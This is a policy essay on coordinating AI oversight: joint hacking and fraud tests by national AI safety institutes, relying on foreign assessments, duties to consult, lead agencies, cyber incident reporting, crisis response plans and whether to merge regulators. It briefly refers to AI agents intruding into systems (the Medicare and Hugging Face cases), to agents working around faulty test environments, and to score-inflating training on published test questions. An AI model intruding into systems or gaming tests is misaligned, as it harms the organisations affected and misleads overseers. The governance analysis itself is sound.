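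In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the AI Office began with the same settings, then each changed different ones. One was temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. On one set of puzzles, raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score by about 39%, while the other model was much less sensitive. South Korea found no significant effect of temperature in the fraud and data-leak tests. A regulator therefore could not apply a standard correction to a foreign score.

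Changing the prompt had no significant effect in the hacking tests. This doesn't contradict the pilot, in which the American team changed several things at once on a different kind of task.

Some of the tests were faulty. The instructions for one puzzle misnamed the file the agent was supposed to use ("encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py"), which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues also found signs of test environment faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. They think more capable models would probably have found ways around these faults, but the reported scores may still be too low.

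In 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance recommends scoring every model's answers by the same rules, but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find the most a model can do. It does not cover agents, attempts to defeat safeguards or the interpretation of results, and an AI regulator would need guidance on all three after the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions. Members plan to work on agents next. Until they finish, the institutes have no shared method for testing agents comparable to the one PulseNet's laboratories use for bacteria.

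### Accepting another authority's assessment

Regulators in other fields already use foreign assessments through regulatory reliance, in which one authority gives significant weight to another's assessment when making its own decision. Lang (2023), in *Regulatory “Reliance” in Global Trade Governance*, takes this definition from the World Health Organization and applies it to trade in food. The relying authority remains responsible for its decision.

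The United States imports meat only from countries whose safety systems it has judged equivalent to its own. In the 1980s, the American meat inspection service had staff in only eight foreign jurisdictions. In the 1990s, it began to assess a country's whole system, including its laws, inspection records, enforcement and laboratories. Many countries were also adopting a common method in which companies identify and control the points where food could become unsafe, which made their systems easier to compare. American officials still require certificates and reinspect meat at the border.

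Lang's account suggests that reliance needs confidence in the foreign system, methods that both sides understand, and a way to keep checking. He identifies four difficulties:

- Arrangements are expensive to set up and maintain.
- Authorities lack agreed and reliable ways to assess each other's systems.
- A country may discriminate arbitrarily between trading partners.
- The rules on either side may change after the agreement.

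### Australia and tests done abroad

According to Piper Alderman, the Australian parliamentary committee suggested that companies training models abroad could meet the proposed Australian requirements through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and related organisations. Australia might then not need to place evaluators in every foreign laboratory. But this would use the network for something its joint exercises did not attempt. The network warned that its February 2025 results did not indicate whether any system was unsafe or ready for release.

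The committee wanted evaluators to have "employee-like access", but the joint exercises mainly tested how models responded and used tools, so individual institutes would have to supply the evidence. The American centre is the obvious choice for an American developer, but it has no legal powers, so it would do poorly in an assessment like the one for meat, which examines a country's enforcement as well as its laboratories. The EU's AI Office would in principle be a better partner, though it may have little time to work on Australian questions.

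Cost might be the easiest to manage of the difficulties Lang raises, since Australia would need to assess only a few institutes. Keeping those assessments useful would be harder, because a developer may update a model several times a year and a test of the old version may miss a new fault. A change of government could also alter an institute's purpose or budget, so Australia would need the right to suspend its reliance on that institute at short notice.

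Chinese developers could face discrimination because China is not a member of the network. Australia might require a Chinese developer to admit Australian evaluators but let an American rival submit results from a test done in the United States. Australia could have good security reasons for the difference, but it should publish its criteria for accepting tests and apply them to each institute.

Membership would be a poor criterion. Adan and colleagues found no record that Canada or Kenya had run a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. The published reports do not show whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles or lacked the means to do more. Either way, Australia would have to check what each institute can do.

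A regulator's legal power to rely on a voluntary, confidential test would depend mainly on the statute, and Australia has not yet passed one. The result may be usable as evidence even if the company volunteered for the test. But if the regulator remains responsible for its decision, it needs to know which version of the model the institute tested, how it ran the test and what it found. If the regulator received only a letter saying that the model passed, it could not explain its decision if someone challenged it in court.

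A company that wants credit for a foreign test can solve much of this problem by letting the institute give the regulator the full report, and the regulator could refuse to accept the test otherwise. A company facing a penalty based on a confidential test would have no reason to agree to this and would probably demand to see the evidence. Foreign tests are therefore likely to be more useful for showing that a company has met a duty than for proving that it has broken one.

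### Limits on sharing

The institutes have become less open about which models they test. The pilot named its model and published the scores. The report on the second exercise named both models but did not match them to their results, and the third report named none. The institutes may have wanted to keep attention on their methods or to stay on good terms with developers. Anonymous results help testers improve their work, but a regulator can't use them to make decisions about a particular product.

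National security also limits sharing. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material on weapons, cyberattacks and ways to defeat safeguards, according to a 2026 post by Britain's AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Criminals could misuse such material. Developers could also train models on published test questions, which would raise the models' scores without making them more capable.

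This is sensible advice for publication, but institutes may need to share more with each other in private. The pilot teams explained their different maths scores only after exchanging code and records. If two institutes disagreed about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, they would need a similar exchange of much more dangerous material.

There is less evidence about political disagreement. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the other institutes used hacking-test software from the American centre. Its absence could be due to politics or a shortage of staff. The White House's request that developers withhold new models from Britain is stronger evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, an Australian regulator relying on the British institute would have had no British test of the model to consider.

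## Which remedies work, and at what cost

An Australian regulator could receive a British test result in time and still not use it, because its officials also need a reason to act and need to know when to do so. Freeman and Rossi group the tools for coordinating agencies into four types: duties to consult, agreements between agencies, joint policymaking, and direction by the president. They prefer these tools to mergers. Freeman had worked in the White House on some of the initiatives they describe, so the successes they report deserve a close look.

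The table groups the main remedies by the obstacle each one addresses.

| Remedy | Obstacle | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | Norms | Good for PulseNet and one joint rule on cars | Shared mistakes |
| Staff exchanges | Norms | Thin | Loss of scarce specialists |
| Duties to consult | Incentives | Can change decisions if ignoring advice has consequences | Delay |
| Joint budgets | Incentives | Thin | Blurred responsibility |
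| Protection for those who report | Incentives | Untested for AI | May shield misconduct |
| Lead agency | Sequencing | Mixed | Other agencies may leave the problem to the leader |
| Fixed triggers and rehearsed plans | Sequencing | Untested for AI | False alarms |
| Merger | All three, in principle | Favourable reports, few measurements | Disruption |

### Shared methods and staff exchanges

The best-documented case of joint work in Freeman and Rossi's article concerns cars. In 2009, American car makers faced three sets of standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set fuel economy in miles per gallon, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was about to limit greenhouse gases in grams per mile, and California had its own limits, which 13 other states had adopted. The two federal agencies also used different computer models to estimate how quickly and cheaply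 car makers could improve.

President Obama announced that EPA and NHTSA would write their vehicle standards together. Their staff formed joint technical teams and often met daily. EPA staff had to answer NHTSA's worry that lighter cars might be less safe, and NHTSA had to consider climate change. NHTSA updated parts of its model with EPA research, but each agency kept its own model. The major carmakers promised not to challenge the standards in court, and California agreed to accept compliance with the federal standards as compliance with its own.

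The Government Accountability Office found that each agency had significant input into both sets of standards. That is good evidence that the agencies worked closely together, but not that they chose better standards. The president also wanted the rule. Joint rules are uncommon. Agencies issued 139 of them in 2010, or 3.9% of all rules.

Britain's AI Security Institute and the medicines regulator, the MHRA, could write a joint test for AI assistants used in hospitals. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) separates the standard a system must meet from the procedure for checking it. The distinction is useful because two agencies can agree that an assistant must propose safe doses and still disagree about which patients to test it on.

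Evidence for staff exchanges is weaker. In 2010 the American departments of defence and homeland security agreed to place senior staff in a joint cyber security unit, but Freeman and Rossi describe the plan rather than its results. They also mention a group of career officials from several departments who met over lunch for 25 years to share information. Secondments take up far more staff time than such lunches. If the AI Security Institute sent one specialist to each of Britain's 13 regulators with AI responsibilities, it could lose up to an eighth of its technical staff.

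### Duties to consult, joint budgets and protection from blame

American laws on consultation range from an invitation to a veto. Freeman and Rossi give examples of five strengths:

- An agency may consult others. The EPA can ask any federal agency for its views before registering a pesticide.
- It must consult. Agencies planning major projects have to ask the wildlife agencies about endangered species.
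- It must reply in public. If the agriculture or health department comments on a proposed pesticide rule within 30 days, the EPA has to publish the comments and its response.
- It must follow the advice unless doing so would conflict with its legal duties. This applies to the regulator that licenses hydroelectric dams.
- It needs the other agency's consent. The Department of the Interior cannot issue rules on coal mining waste until the EPA agrees.

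A duty to consult can be stronger in practice than its wording suggests. Under the Endangered Species Act (ESA), the wildlife agencies only give advice, but an agency that ignores it risks penalties and defeat in court, so the advice works almost like a veto. In *NEPA, the ESA, and the Tradeoffs of Interagency Coordination*, Camacho and Glicksman (2020) compare the ESA with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires environmental impact statements, and argue for deciding separately for each function how much coordination to require.

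For AI products, requiring regulators to reply to the institute's advice looks like the best compromise. The MHRA would keep the final decision on a hospital's AI assistant, but would have to explain its reasons if it rejected the advice. Some replies would have to stay confidential to protect developers' secrets, and a parliamentary committee could read those in private.

Consultation takes staff time, and the risk of delay grows with every agency that must consent. If each of four agencies has a 10% chance of answering late, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that at least one delays the decision is 34%. A time limit like the EPA's 30 days reduces the problem, as long as the lead agency can proceed without an answer.

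Joint budgets change incentives more directly, because an agency no longer pays for work that benefits only its partner. In the strongest American example, the Director of National Intelligence has some control over the money and staff of the intelligence agencies. Freeman and Rossi do not show that this control improved intelligence, and the director still has to negotiate with the Department of Defense's intelligence units.

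Agencies could also share credit and blame. In the earlier example of an uncertain warning, the institute expected to lose 1.1 units by sending it, and the regulator expected to gain 1.5. If they shared all credit and blame equally, each would expect to gain 0.2, so the institute would send the warning. A joint budget can share money this way, but it can't share blame, because ministers and newspapers decide who gets it.

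Sharing blame also makes it harder for the public to know whom to hold responsible. Shah suggests involving the president before agencies begin coordinating, so that an elected official is answerable for the result. Publishing a reply to advice would also help, because it would record who gave what advice and who made the decision.

Limited-use protection is for companies that report incidents, so the institute in the example would need something different, such as an agreement with ministers that nobody will criticise it for a warning given in good faith. The agreement should cover only warnings backed by evidence, or the institute might pass on every odd result.

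### Choosing a leader

The United States' first attempt at naming a lead agency for power line approvals did not work. In 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate approvals for lines across federal land. Nine agencies signed an agreement in 2006 confirming the department's lead role, but applicants still had to go from one agency to the next.

The agencies signed a new agreement in 2009. It gave the departments of the interior and agriculture, which manage most federal land, the lead on transmission lines there. It also set deadlines and created a single record so that agencies could review an application at the same time. Freeman and Rossi credit the agreement with preventing duplicate work, but they wrote less than three years later, too soon to know how many lines it had helped get built.

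The Department of Energy had been asked to lead a process in which other departments made the important decisions. This suggests that the lead agency should be one that already controls the main decision. The effect of changing the lead agency is hard to isolate, however, because the 2009 agreement also changed the deadlines and the record, and the White House took part in the negotiations.

On this reasoning, the MHRA should lead when a hospital's AI assistant proposes dangerous doses, because it can take the product off the wards. The NCSC would be better placed to lead when an agent has entered other organisations' computers. If an incident involves both, someone has to decide which agency leads. After the financial crisis, Congress gave the new Financial Stability Oversight Council the task of resolving disputes between financial regulators. Britain could give a named minister the same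 task for AI incidents.

A lead agency cannot use powers that no agency has, as the Northern Rock case showed. It may also neglect matters outside its own field, and the other agencies may assume it is handling them.

### One place to report cyberattacks

A single reporting point would spare companies from working out which agencies to tell during an emergency. American officials have tried for several years to simplify cyberattack reporting but have made little progress so far.

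In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that it had counted 52 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, 45 in force and seven proposed. It recommended a common definition of a reportable incident, common deadlines and a model form. The recommendations did not bind the agencies that had written the requirements.

Congress had already created a possible central channel. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires organisations in 16 sectors to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. These duties cannot begin until CISA issues a final rule that defines who must report and which incidents count.

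| Date | Progress of the rule |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | The act becomes law |
| April 2024 | CISA publishes a proposed rule |
| Autumn 2025 | The legal deadline for the final rule passes |
| May 2026 | A later target date passes |
| June 2026 | CISA holds meetings to hear more views |
| 4 September 2026 | The final rule is still unpublished |

The law firm alert *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the legal deadline, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025) gives the May target. A gap in the department's funding delayed the meetings, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) thought the rule was unlikely to be published in September because a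 White House review could take up to 90 days.

To prevent duplicate reports, the act includes an exception for companies that the law already requires to send another federal agency substantially similar information on a substantially similar timetable. They need not report to CISA if that agency has an agreement to share the report with it. In the proposed rule, CISA named no existing requirement that would qualify. At the June meetings, companies were still asking CISA to align the rule with those of other agencies. CISA promised to coordinate with them but did not commit to revisiting the test for the exception.

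A common form could collect the basic facts about an incident once, but the reporting deadlines would still differ. A company that owns hospitals may have up to 60 days to tell the health department about a leak of patients' data. If its shares are publicly traded, it must also tell investors within four business days of deciding that an incident is material to them. Neither deadline closely matches CISA's 72 hours, because patients, investors and cyber responders need different information at different times.

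The law's demanding exception and disputes over scope explain the slow progress better than rivalry between agencies does. Companies told CISA that its broad definition of an incident would flood the agency with low-value reports. They also worried that collecting details of their unrepaired weaknesses in one place would let an attacker find them all. Fein and colleagues describe no dispute over jurisdiction, but one would be unlikely to come up in public meetings with industry.

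Two features of the American system would suit AI incidents. Companies may send a short report and add to it later, so they would not have to wait to establish the facts, as OpenAI said it had done with the Medicare intrusion. The act also bars regulators from basing enforcement on what a company reports to CISA.

Governments have fewer AI reporting rules to reconcile, so they could agree on a shared definition and reporting form before each agency writes its own. A single reporting point also needs staff to read the reports and pass them on. If it works like the public mailbox at Services Australia, every agency will receive reports late.

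### Exchanging plans before a crisis

Agencies usually keep their emergency plans to themselves, so officials may discover in a crisis that each expected another to act. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to reveal such misunderstandings earlier. A public authority would keep a library of possible emergencies chosen by an independent panel. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps and overlaps.

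Mengesha argues that organisations prepare too little because each pays for its own preparations while everyone shares the benefits. Knowing how others will respond should make preparing more worthwhile. He cites climate cooperation experiments in which people contributed much less when they did not know where the threshold for catastrophe lay. These experiments support the registry only indirectly, because participants would learn each other's plans from it but not where the threshold lies.

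Companies with good plans could get lighter regulation or access to public computing. They could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. A bond would have little effect on a government agency, because losing it would only move public money between accounts. Mengesha accepts that organisations might file impressive plans they cannot carry out, or treat the filing itself as preparation. His minimum version needs a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans, and regular exercises.

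Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, would go further and give safety institutes formal duties in a crisis. They also want governments to define in advance the conditions for emergency decisions, subject to democratic accountability. Their studies of the financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the coronavirus pandemic suggest that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions and experts. That finding supports preparation in general, but provides little evidence of how well predefined conditions work.

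For the hospital assistant, a plan could be quite short:

- **Trigger:** Three hospitals report the same dosing error within a week of a model update.
- **Recipient:** The MHRA's duty officer receives the reports, with copies to the AI Security Institute.
- **Deadline:** The MHRA acts within 24 hours of the third report, even if nobody has found the cause.
- **Action:** The software company saves the faulty version and its logs for the institute, and the MHRA has every hospital switch off the dosing function.

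Mengesha's plans would contain the trigger and the action, but he does not specify a recipient or a deadline. The Medicare case suggests adding both, since nobody had told Services Australia that it should notify the safety institute, or how soon.

The number of reports needed to set off the trigger matters a great deal. Suppose 100 hospitals use the assistant and its model changes once a month. In the week after an update, each hospital has a 1% chance of reporting such an error for an unrelated reason. A rare fault in the new model would give each hospital a further 2% chance of reporting one.

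| Reports needed | False alarms a year with a sound model | Chance of catching the rare fault within a week |
|---|---|---|
| One | About 8 | 95% |
| Two | About 3 | 80% |
| Three | About 1 | 58% |

If a more common fault gave each hospital a further 10% chance of reporting an error, any of these triggers would almost certainly set off the plan. For rare faults, the MHRA would have to weigh the harm from wrong doses against the loss of the dosing function at 100 hospitals for a day. It is better placed than the institute to make that judgement, so it should choose the number.

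Mengesha reports no trial of the registry, and the figures in the hospital example are invented. Nobody knows how often hospitals would recognise and report the same error, since busy pharmacists may simply correct it without reporting it. It is also unclear whether the duty officer would act at 100 hospitals on the basis of three unexplained reports. A rehearsal could test the officer's decision and check that the company can save the old version, but it would not show how many real errors go unreported.

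### Two checks or one

Eliminating every overlap between agencies would save money but make some failures more likely. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication can make government more reliable, much as a second engine does for an aircraft. If two agencies each miss 20% of faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of faults will get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss the same faults because they use the same flawed test, 20% will still get past both.

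Most real cases would fall in between. If half of each agency's misses come from a flaw that their tests share, and the rest are unrelated, the two agencies together will miss about 11% of faults. A shared flaw therefore removes much of the benefit of a second check.

Overlap also produces more false alarms. If each agency wrongly objects to 10% of sound products, and either can stop a release, together they will stop 19% of sound products. Requiring both to object would cut that to 1%, but would let through 36% of faulty products, more than either agency would alone. A second check therefore improves safety only if one agency's objection is enough to stop the product or start a closer examination.

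Landau warns about shared methods. National safety institutes need to record results in the same way so that they can compare them, but if they all adopt one test, its flaws will affect every country that relies on it. The two American car regulators found a sensible compromise by sharing research while keeping separate models. The institutes could likewise share their records and scoring rules but write some of their test questions separately.

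*Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2020) treats overlapping powers and coordination as separate choices, and uses Congress's restructuring of banking regulation to explore the harm from confusing them. For example, two institutes can test the same model without consulting each other, and two regulators with entirely different powers can plan a response together.

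### One AI regulator or several

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single AI regulator for Britain. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a new AI agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed at the same hearing and preferred to rely on existing regulators, with rules for particular uses of AI. Freeman and Rossi make a fuller case for coordinating several agencies, though they were not writing about AI.

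They argue that a merger can turn disputes between agencies into disputes within one. Their main example is the Department of Homeland Security, which took over functions from more than 40 agencies after the attacks of 2001. They cite continuing disputes over drug investigations, which the Government Accountability Office feared could duplicate work and endanger officers. But one party to those disputes was the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had remained in the Department of Justice. The disputes are therefore better evidence of continuing conflict between a merged agency and outside agencies than of conflict within it.

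Supporters of a single regulator can answer that its head could settle an internal dispute in an afternoon. Ministers would have to settle a dispute between the MHRA and the AI Security Institute. But separate agencies are more likely to disagree publicly, while the public might never learn that testers inside a single regulator had objected.

A merger also disrupts work while it is under way. Denmark carried out fewer food inspections while it was combining its inspectors. Legislators rarely agree to a merger in normal times. Congress kept the two main regulators of American securities and futures separate even after the financial crisis, and Freeman and Rossi think only the sense of emergency in 2001 made the homeland security merger possible. An AI disaster might create a similar opportunity, but staff would then be changing employers when the government needed them most.

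The disagreement depends largely on which decisions require the same knowledge. Testing a frontier model takes much the same skills whether a hospital or a bank will use it, and a body that receives incident reports from every sector can notice a fault that one sector's reports would not reveal. There is a good case for giving each of these jobs to one organisation. But deciding whether a ward can manage without its AI assistant requires knowledge of patients and staff, so the MHRA should keep that decision.

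Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed something close to this division. His private member's bill would create an AI Authority to look for gaps between existing regulators and align their approaches, without replacing them. This arrangement would be less disruptive than a merger, but an authority that could only encourage other regulators might end up like the Department of Energy in 2006, which was in charge of a process in which others made the decisions.
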